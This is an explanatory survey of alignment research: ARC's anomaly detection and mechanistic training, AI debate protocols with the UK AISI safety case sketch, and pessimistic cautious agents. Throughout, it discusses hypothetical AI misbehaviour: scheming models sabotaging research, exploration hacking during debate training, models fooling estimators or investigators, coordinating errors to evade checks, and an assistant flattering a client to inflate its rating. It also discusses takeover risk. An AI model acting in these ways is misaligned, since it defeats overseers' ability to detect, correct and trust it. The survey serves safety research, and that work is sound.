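Matolcsi, who criticised the rest of ARC's agenda in 2025, doubts that anyone can distinguish harmless novelty from tampering. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and the AI system shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. He suspects that even a slightly unfamiliar drill could set off the alarm, whereas others at ARC expected false alarms only in much stranger situations. He isn't sure this disagreement is meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm for raising the alarm.

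Matolcsi also describes a newer version of the two-sensor idea. If the AI system carries out only half of an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Checking what the predictor expects from partial plans might therefore reveal tampering. He likes the idea but doesn't see how it relates to heuristic explanations.

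It would also go wrong in some cases. If a robber attacks the cameras and the AI system defends them, carrying out only half of the defence leaves some cameras working and others showing a false picture, so the honest system looks guilty. ARC had no solution for this. If the AI system hires people to do the tampering, half of its own actions may not produce any contradiction. ARC hoped to remove parts of the explanation rather than parts of the plan, but Matolcsi never understood how this would work. He has no idea, for example, whether the predicted pictures would still agree if someone deleted "gravity is constant".

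Deceptive alignment raises a harder problem, because the normal and abnormal causes may be the same. A scheming model does whatever serves its long-term goal, both when it behaves well in training and when it attacks later, so a broad description of its usual reason also covers the attack. A narrow description would catch the attack but flag many cases that are new but harmless. The training data might even contain small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed, which would make sabotage part of normal behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* also treats telling mechanisms apart as a separate problem from finding explanations.

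To avoid arguing about what counts as normal, ARC often assumed that it had a slow model it could trust. An anomaly was then any case where a faster, untrusted model gave a different answer from the slow one, and the detector had to flag these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi thinks this barely helps. For instance, the slow model might choose chess moves by searching through every possible continuation, while the fast one is a neural network. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how anyone would match the network's internal values to parts of that search.

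### On hold at ARC

In June 2026, Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the hope of detecting when a model does well for the wrong reasons seems sensible in plain English, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. He thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, and many of his colleagues are still optimistic. But he lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan, and it is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain why models get a low loss.

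Christiano still expects explanations to help with this eventually. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he says explaining the patterns people observe should make it possible to define a training loss in terms of what causes those patterns. ARC has spent little time on the details recently because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, someone answering for ARC explains how far ARC might get without this step. An estimator could give the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model can also fool the investigators. People could also ask about a more thorough investigation, such as one done after shutting down every AI system. The commenter thinks answers to such questions would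 give ARC most of what it wants but would be far from bulletproof. ARC would still eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations.

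## Turning estimates into a training method

In his June 2026 account for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer describes how training would use estimates. While a model trains, another process records each piece of structure that enters the weights and turns it into advice for an estimator. The estimator combines this advice with a description of the model's inputs to estimate a safety-relevant quantity, such as the probability of catastrophe. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the estimate. Catastrophes include indirect ones, such as a coup attempted by a successor whose training the model sabotaged.

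| Step | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| Record structure during training | No working method |
| Turn the record into advice | A guess that advice should be a kind of compression, but no fully understood example |
| Estimate a safety-relevant quantity | Algorithms for wide random networks with normally distributed inputs, including some rare events |
| Train the model against the estimate | One small test, in which a network learned to imitate a random one |

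The last two steps have run together once, in that small test, without advice. For trained networks, ARC's work on AlgZoo comes closest to the whole sequence, but there people found the structure by hand, in networks with at most 32 parameters.

### Training on an event that never appears

Ordinary gradient descent measures the loss on a batch of sampled inputs. In what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls mechanistic training, gradient descent would instead lower an estimate of the loss deduced from the weights. ARC expects the resulting models to generalise very differently, because the two methods make different kinds of errors. The difference should be greatest for events that are very rare but have a very high loss.

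Suppose a catastrophe has a loss of 10 billion and a probability $p(\theta)$ that depends on the weights. The average loss is then

$$\text{ordinary loss} + 10^{10}\,p(\theta).$$

If $p(\theta)$ is 1 in 10 billion, the catastrophe adds 1 to the average loss, which may be more than everything else combined. But a training run that samples a billion inputs has about a 90% chance of never including the catastrophe. Every batch then gives a gradient of zero for the second term, and the model doesn't learn to avoid the catastrophe. If the catastrophe does appear in a batch of 1,000 inputs, it adds 10 million to that batch's average loss and causes one enormous, erratic step. An estimator that can deduce $p(\theta)$ gives a moderate gradient at every step. A rough estimate would be enough, provided it falls when the true probability falls. The model might do slightly worse at its ordinary work,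 because it would use some of its capacity to avoid the catastrophe.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano similarly contrasts behavioural and mechanistic losses. A behavioural loss can't distinguish the two invoice models from the start of this report, so developers have to hope that some detail of the training set-up favours the honest one. A mechanistic loss can depend on what a model would do with inputs that nobody has sampled, so it could penalise the model with the hidden rule.

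Training on an estimate also creates a new risk, because gradient descent will find weights that make the estimate low, whether they make the model safer or exploit something the estimator misses. A commenter asked Christiano why training-gaming models wouldn't learn to fool the explanation instead of the behavioural test. He answered that ARC would analyse how its algorithm handles a model that is trying to get a low loss or scheming to take over, and confirm that the algorithm still detects the bad behaviour. ARC would have to prove that it does, and there is no such proof yet.

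Winer's intuition is that a single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but many neurons together can be. Analysing a network one neuron at a time therefore isn't enough. To be hard to fool, an estimator might need to divide the computation into simple parts that can't coordinate. Many of ARC's algorithms attempt this by writing the estimate as a combination of terms that, as far as anyone can tell, are uncorrelated.

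### How much extra cost would be acceptable?

Winer wants a "manageable" alignment tax but gives no number. Neyman and colleagues would accept a tax of 100%, but its exact size matters less than how it grows with training compute. If the compute needed to build the explanation grows with the square of the training compute, a training run 1,000 times larger needs a million times more compute for its explanation. Christiano would rule this out, since he is willing to drop any method that scales worse than training.

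Winer considers it very loosely correct to describe ARC's proposal as training a second model that is honest by construction, since the estimator and its advice are supposed to contain everything the neural network has learned. He expects developers to use this second system to align the network and then, for economic reasons, deploy only the network. Most of the overhead would therefore occur during training, and the deployed system wouldn't need to run an estimate for every answer.

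### Learning about the world from samples

ARC's working estimators require an exact description of the input distribution, but a deployed model receives whatever people send it. Somebody has to measure how often people want homework help and how often they want relationship advice, because this can't be learned by analyzing the weights.

ARC therefore allows sampling for learning about the world, but not about the model. Winer's reason is that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in this way. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data.

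His simplest example has an input $x$ that is one number from a normal distribution with known variance, here 1, and an unknown mean. The task is to estimate the average of $f(x)$ from $T$ samples. Ordinary sampling computes $f$ for every sample and averages the results. The alternative uses the samples only to estimate the mean of $x$, and then calculates the average of $f$ over a normal distribution with that mean. For large $T$, the expected squared errors are approximately

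$$\frac{\text{Var}[f(x)]}{T} \text{ for sampling} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\text{Cov}[f(x),x]^2}{T} \text{ for the alternative.}$$

The alternative's error is never larger than that of ordinary sampling, and the two are equal only when $f$ is a straight line. If the true mean is 0 and $f$ is a ReLU, the error is $0.341/T$ for ordinary sampling and $0.25/T$ for the alternative. The advantage is much greater for rare events. Let $f$ be 1 when $x$ exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average is about 1 in 740. With 1,000 samples, the typical error is 86% of the true probability for ordinary sampling and 10% for the alternative.

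This works because the alternative assumes the right shape for the distribution. If 1 input in 100 instead came from a normal distribution with the same mean but three times the standard deviation, the true probability of exceeding 3 would be more than twice the estimate, and collecting more samples wouldn't correct the estimate.

Real inputs need a much more flexible description. Winer suggests one produced by a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic images. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also expects to describe the world with hypotheses learned from data, and accepts that these must generalise well. ARC would still rely on some machine learning to generalise, which it set out to avoid, but only for predictions about the world, not for an agent's motives.

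The distinction between the model and the world may also become harder to maintain. Other commenters asked whether the approach still works when AI systems keep learning after deployment, or when many of them interact over long periods. If a model's inputs come mostly from other AI systems, or from people it has already influenced, something *has* optimised the process that generates them. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real data, although in the few months before June 2026 the problem went from one nobody knew how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions.

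### What should the estimator measure?

Gradient descent needs a quantity to improve. Winer says ARC needs a mathematically well-defined function that takes a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, and scores how good they are. The function can be slow and impractical to compute, because the estimator only has to estimate its value. The catastrophe detector is a limited example because it distinguishes disasters from everything else but doesn't identify which harmless outputs are helpful.

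Nobody has found a short set of mathematical rules that captures morality, so Winer would have the AI system defer to people. It could defer to what the user will actually think later, or to its own guess about what an idealised future version of the user would think. He prefers a modest version, in which the system helps users stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leaves hard questions to their future selves.

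But the system can influence its future judge. Suppose an assistant manages someone's savings, and its score is the rating the client gives after ten years. One plan earns good returns and would get a rating of 8. Another earns less but has the assistant send the client flattering reports and discourage comparisons with other funds, which brings the rating to 9. A system trained on the rating would choose the second plan. ARC wants "decoupled" feedback, which would reflect the client's eventual judgment of the results without rewarding the assistant for changing that judgment.

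A complete ban on influence wouldn't work, because the client can't judge the results well without learning something about investment, and may learn it from the assistant, so the definition has to separate teaching from manipulation. Winer calls this a real technical problem and suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model to defer in either way. He also thinks the choice of target is the most neglected part of the agenda, and doesn't expect anyone to be able to test solutions for years.

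One commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that the weights contain the information needed to judge alignment, which the commenter sees as a relation between a system, the people it serves, what they meant and what happens as a result. Literal obedience can be useful in one setting and negligent in another. To decide whether an employee acted as a manager intended, we would need to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, who else was affected and whether the employee could have asked. There are also endless ways to simplify a network's computation, and nothing inside the network shows which simplification keeps the distinctions people care about. The commenter accepts that mechanistic analysis could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system read data it shouldn't have or took an irreversible step without confirmation.

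This objection seems right about the weights, but ARC treats the target as a separate part of its plan and doesn't expect to find it in the weights. The objection therefore applies to a part of the plan that ARC has barely started on. It is also less serious for catastrophes than for ordinary helpfulness, since people who disagree about what a manager wanted would mostly agree that a coup was a disaster. In reply to another question, Christiano says that ARC currently studies computations whose meaning is exact and will then move to things people can observe. He admits that his ideas about the next step, referring to the hidden causes of observations, are far from complete.

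### What is the work worth?

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's argument for the work starts from his estimate of a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its ambitious goals before then. Those goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, to do this for networks trained on real-world data, and to make estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't, but they don't include a finished target.

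He thinks ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Suppose that success would halve the risk and that ARC's work during those years accounts for four percentage points of the 10% chance of success. The relative reduction is then $0.04 \times 0.5 = 2\%$, which gives his figure. The inputs are guesses, so the result mainly shows how work that is unlikely to succeed could still be worth pursuing. One commenter pointed out a possible downside, which is that compressed explanations of how AI systems do difficult things might help people build more efficient systems.

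Jacob Hilton's case depends only on finding a formal framework for heuristic arguments that applies convincingly to neural networks, not on completing the whole pipeline. He compares how useful such a framework would likely be to how useful it would be to completely reverse-engineer networks. On this view, estimating the probability of rare catastrophes and detecting anomalies are mainly proofs of concept, which ARC can revise. This makes his case easier to believe but also vaguer.

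Christiano gives one of the main arguments against working on ARC's project, which is that developers are not yet pushing existing methods to their limits. He considers it fairly likely that those methods could in principle control broadly superhuman AI, but that AI takes over anyway because people applied them badly. In that case, a researcher might do more good by improving existing methods.

Others are more optimistic about current methods. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, since no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, likewise argues that developers can improve safeguards step by step as their models improve. Dalrymple,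 the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. These views date from March 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* thinks Christiano is too generous to existing methods. The commenter sees little in deployed alignment work beyond ordinary reinforcement learning on loosely relevant tasks, and says recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at similar rates in all models despite large differences in investment in alignment. If this is right, a replacement is more urgent, but ARC's isn't necessarily the right one.

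Christiano has since sounded more worried about the overall situation and no more confident about ARC. In October he put ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026). In lectures that November, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he called current fixes "promising but partial" and compared the chance of takeover on the fastest path of development to a coin flip.

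According to the summary of his interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few model generations, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Several such approaches could together give a 70–80% chance that one of them works, but only if their failures are fairly independent, and in August he described those failures as highly correlated. He may have become more pessimistic, or he may expect superintelligence to be harder to control than broadly superhuman AI.

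Rapid AI progress both hurts and helps ARC's chances. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as giving a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. In August he thought ARC might need 6 to 12 months to learn that its approach was failing, so even a success could come too late. But he also cites AI systems' recent performance in mathematics and computer science research, the kind of work ARC does. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible. Automation should help most with designing estimators, because a computer can score each attempt against sampling. It will probably help less with choosing a target, because nobody has yet defined a correct answer.

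## Debate: guarantees that hold if training succeeds

Researchers who work on debate try to design a training game in which honest answers earn the most reward, even on questions that people can't judge directly. ARC instead wants to analyse a trained model's weights.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train the systems by having them play against each other. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

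Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of these points, but only has to decide whether Bob's last claim is true.

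### Finding a lie by halving

Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. There are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says 7. In each round she must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob challenges one half.

| Range | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
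| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks the additions and sees that $15 = 3 \times 5$, so Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but if her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. For numbers below $2^{100}$, the same game takes only 100 rounds.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single AI system offered an answer and its evidence, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, where the evidence for a correct answer is quick to check.

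Perfect play is a large assumption, because Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. The debaters came close to perfect play in the paper's one experiment, but the task was tiny. The judge was a small network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them. In the 88.9% case, the liar had to commit to one false answer at the start. Accuracy was 74.4% when it could change its answer.

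### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called these obfuscated arguments, a term unrelated to program obfuscation.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, the product of two unknown primes, is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, so she and her opponent, Bob, both know the claim is false. Alice splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he could always tell, he could find the factor in about 1,000 rounds of halving, but nobody knows how to find it.

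People can use the same trick without cryptography. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue for the subclaim, then repeat the process many times. If the answer is wrong, about half of the subclaims will be false, and nobody needs to know which ones.

The judge can't reject all long arguments that depend on every step, because honest arguments often do too. In two honest examples, Barnes and Christiano had around 30 steps after writing out less than half of the argument. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may only be able to trust an argument if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make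 it wrong.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find an error by going through the steps himself, which takes about as much work as doing the calculation.

An honest debater can provably win a debate about a calculation with $T$ steps using roughly $T \log T$ effort, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with $T$. The proof uses cross-examination, in which the judge questions a separate copy of a debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so a dishonest debater can't tailor its answers to what was said there.

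People don't always agree, so another version of the protocol treats human judgments as probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. She says three quarters of people would find a flaw in one study. If Bob objects, human raters look at it, and Alice loses if the share who find a flaw is too far from three quarters.

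Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long calculation. The theorem therefore assumes that changing every human probability by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$, for some fixed $K$. The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$ but still not with $T$. With the constants in the published protocol and $K = 1$, settling one objection takes about 20 million judgments, although a sharper proof might need far fewer.

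The more basic limitation is that Alice needs a complete argument that people could check if they had the time. For a large program, she would have to explain how and why every piece of code works. A powerful AI system may reach a correct answer by a method that has no human-readable explanation of manageable length.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to dividing claims into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides the claim, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give probabilities.

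1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the parts.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the original question. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
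5. Alice picks one part, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and give each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice then picks a part and says that 90% is too low, and a human judges whether the part is true. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing from the obfuscation.

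But a dishonest Bob can use the same probabilities against an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and depends on 50 parts that are all true. If Bob says that exactly one is false, he denies the whole claim while being only 2 percentage points wrong about each part, so Alice has no large error to point to. The theorem rules out such delicate arguments by assuming $\rho$-stability:

$$\Pr[z'_i \ne z_i] \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every part } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z') \ne M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

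Here $z$ lists the correct answers to the parts, $z'$ is a version with random errors, and $M$ combines the parts into an answer to the whole question. The errors may be correlated in any way. The argument with 50 parts has $\rho = 50$. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has $\rho = 4$, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

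For a debate with $d$ levels of division, the theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the answers to all the parts and divides the question stably, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average to $\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where $\eta$ is as small as one likes if Bob has enough compute.

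Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice knows only a delicate argument for a true claim, she loses. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers, but it doesn't reward false ones.

It follows that more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of Alice's answers are correct if she uses her best strategy given that Bob always finds his best reply, an arrangement called a Stackelberg equilibrium. The assumptions have to hold on nearly every question, though. With $\rho = 4$, $d = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers, but only if stability and Alice's knowledge each fail on no more than about one question in 400,000. The bound on Bob's effort also includes a factor of $1/\eta^2$, which is about 170 billion here, although the true requirement may be much lower. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and Brown-Cohen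 and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026.

### A simpler protocol and a limit

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, get a stronger result for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into parts and gives an answer for each. Bob can either win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a part to pursue.

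Suppose Alice says that two thirds of published papers support her claim, when in fact most don't. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she calls supportive. If Bob picks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie, even if he doesn't know where the lies are. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single lie could decide the result, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive.

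With $d$ levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least $1/\rho^d$. For $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, he needs about 1,000 debates on average. If each claim had 99 parts, checking every part would take $99^5$, or about 9.5 billion, judgments. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one covers each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

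Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. This largely confirms the suspicion in *Debate update* that we can trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. To do better, theorists would have to assume something about the structure of human judgments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead explores having a single AI system prove its answer to the judge without an opponent.

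### What else must be true

All these theorems are about strategies, and a developer's trained network may not play the strategies they describe. The guarantee holds only "in the limit", meaning that nearly all the answers are correct if training brings the debaters to equilibrium and human judgments are good enough.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a system won't cause serious harm where its developers plan to use it. This sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre.

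| What the developer has to show | Proposed evidence | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | Further training brings little improvement, and a proof shows that an efficient solution exists | Models may avoid exploring, or training may settle somewhere else |
| Answers at equilibrium are mostly correct | Theorems about the protocol, and tests of human judges | Systematic human error, unstable arguments, and truths that nobody can argue for step by step |
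| The error rate stays low in use | Developers keep training the agent on its real work | Training after the fact can't undo a catastrophe |
| A low error rate is enough | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The agent may coordinate its errors |

Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

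### Will training reach the equilibrium?

A model might engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. For instance, Bob might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. A deceptively aligned model would have an obvious motive to do this, and Buhl and colleagues admit they don't know how to rule it out.

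They think the problem is at least better defined than detecting scheming, because a developer only has to show that the model isn't giving up much reward. One test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't benefiting from unexplored weaknesses, but the test is useless if Bob still holds back. They also suggest using heuristic explanations to predict whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because of poor exploration. Debate would then depend on the kind of tool ARC is trying to build.

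According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, developers can use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has worked, because it must fall below a known threshold if she often answers wrongly. This holds only if Bob plays close to his best reply. If he is holding back, Alice can earn a high payoff with false answers.

Training may also fail without bad intent. The proof of soundness constructs Bob by a form of gradient descent that uses the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists but doesn't show that training will find him. The suggested remedy is to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train, since Bob's best strategy no longer depends on Alice's. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising stronger AI systems should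 centre on learning, because a winning strategy is of little use if the debaters can't learn it.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Random human errors should average out over many debates, but debaters learn to exploit systematic ones. Irving and colleagues already worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human input to be one of the hardest parts of their safety case. They suggest identifying the kinds of questions on which people are biased and letting debaters block those questions.

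A judge who sees only the last step can also miss a mistake in how the steps fit together. For example, Alice might use a word in different senses in different parts of her argument. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate has none. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can also mislead the judge with true statements by choosing how to frame them. The judge may then reach the right verdict on the claim and still come away with a false impression.

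*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges believed before each debate, so that answers they already knew wouldn't count as a success for debate. Judges who started with less confidence benefited more. The result in the title is encouraging for human judges but a problem for the safety case, which uses a model that imitates human judges to decide who wins. Developers would have to show that this model's verdicts change when people's would.

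### When one mistake is too many

The safety case applies only to low-stakes settings, where a small number of bad decisions can't do much damage. Suppose the research agent takes 500 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage takes 20 bad actions. An average run has 5 bad actions, too few for sabotage. But an agent that takes 20 bad actions in every fourth run and none in the others has the same error rate, so the developer must also show that errors don't cluster in particular runs.

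Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining and resetting the data centre to make coordination harder. They would also have a "checker" model debate every finished paper several times, and accept the paper only if it passed each time. Repetition helps with random errors, but a paper with a flaw that judges consistently overlook could pass every time.

In a high-stakes setting, a single action might cause a catastrophe before the model can be retrained. One proposal is to debate many possible actions before the agent carries any of them out. Another is that judges may be better at noticing severe errors than minor ones, so the remaining errors would be mostly harmless. The safety case expresses little confidence in either, and offers the more modest hope that developers can keep early systems in low-stakes settings and use them for research on the high-stakes problem. A guarantee that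 95% or even 99.9% of answers are correct doesn't exclude one disastrous answer, and ARC's work on rare catastrophes addresses this problem more directly.

### Experiments and practical use

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in experiments with human and AI judges, debate led to more accurate verdicts than a single AI adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But Buhl and colleagues note that the gains came when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read. As of 2025, the gains had not carried over to cases where the debaters had little or no extra information. This matters because debate is meant for AI systems that reason better than their judges.

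*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training reduces reward hacking when an AI system provides the training feedback. It leaves to future work whether this holds for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, and whether debate training affects scheming or deception.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols like debate in production. The closest example Li and colleagues mention is large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But a proof usually fails if any step is wrong, so the stability assumption is least likely to hold in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for questions that depend on many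 pieces of uncertain evidence.

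## Guarantees for agents that act cautiously under uncertainty

A cautious agent considers many hypotheses about its environment, drops the least probable, and acts only if the result is acceptable under every remaining hypothesis.

### Three hypotheses about a boiler

Suppose an agent can run a boiler on low or high heat. Low heat always earns a reward of 0.5, but the reward for high heat depends on the boiler's condition. The agent then hears a rattle.

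| Hypothesis | Reward for high heat | Prior | Chance of a rattle | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boiler is sound | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| A valve is worn | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| A crack makes it burst on high heat | 0 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The posterior is each hypothesis's probability after the rattle. By Bayes' rule, it equals the hypothesis's product in the fifth column divided by the column's total, 0.22.

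The agent considers hypotheses in order of probability, adding each to its set until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, here 0.85. Before the rattle, "sound" and "worn valve" add up to 0.90, so the agent ignores the possible crack and chooses high heat, which earns at least 0.8 under both. After the rattle, they add up to only 0.82, so the agent must include the crack too. The worst-case reward for high heat is now 0, so the agent chooses low heat. An agent that maximised its average reward would still choose high heat, because its average of 0.68 is higher than that of low heat.

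The result depends on $\beta$. At 0.80, the agent would ignore the crack even after the rattle.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020) proposed this rule in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent plans its whole future, and each of its hypotheses predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can let a mentor, such as a human, choose an action. To decide when to defer, it randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if all its own plans have a worst-case reward of 0.

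Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also outperform its mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

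Their safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment $\mu$. The proof uses an imaginary environment $\mu_E$ that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. The number $c_E$ is the prior of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the two environments predict the same things, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps $\mu_E$, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case reward of 0.

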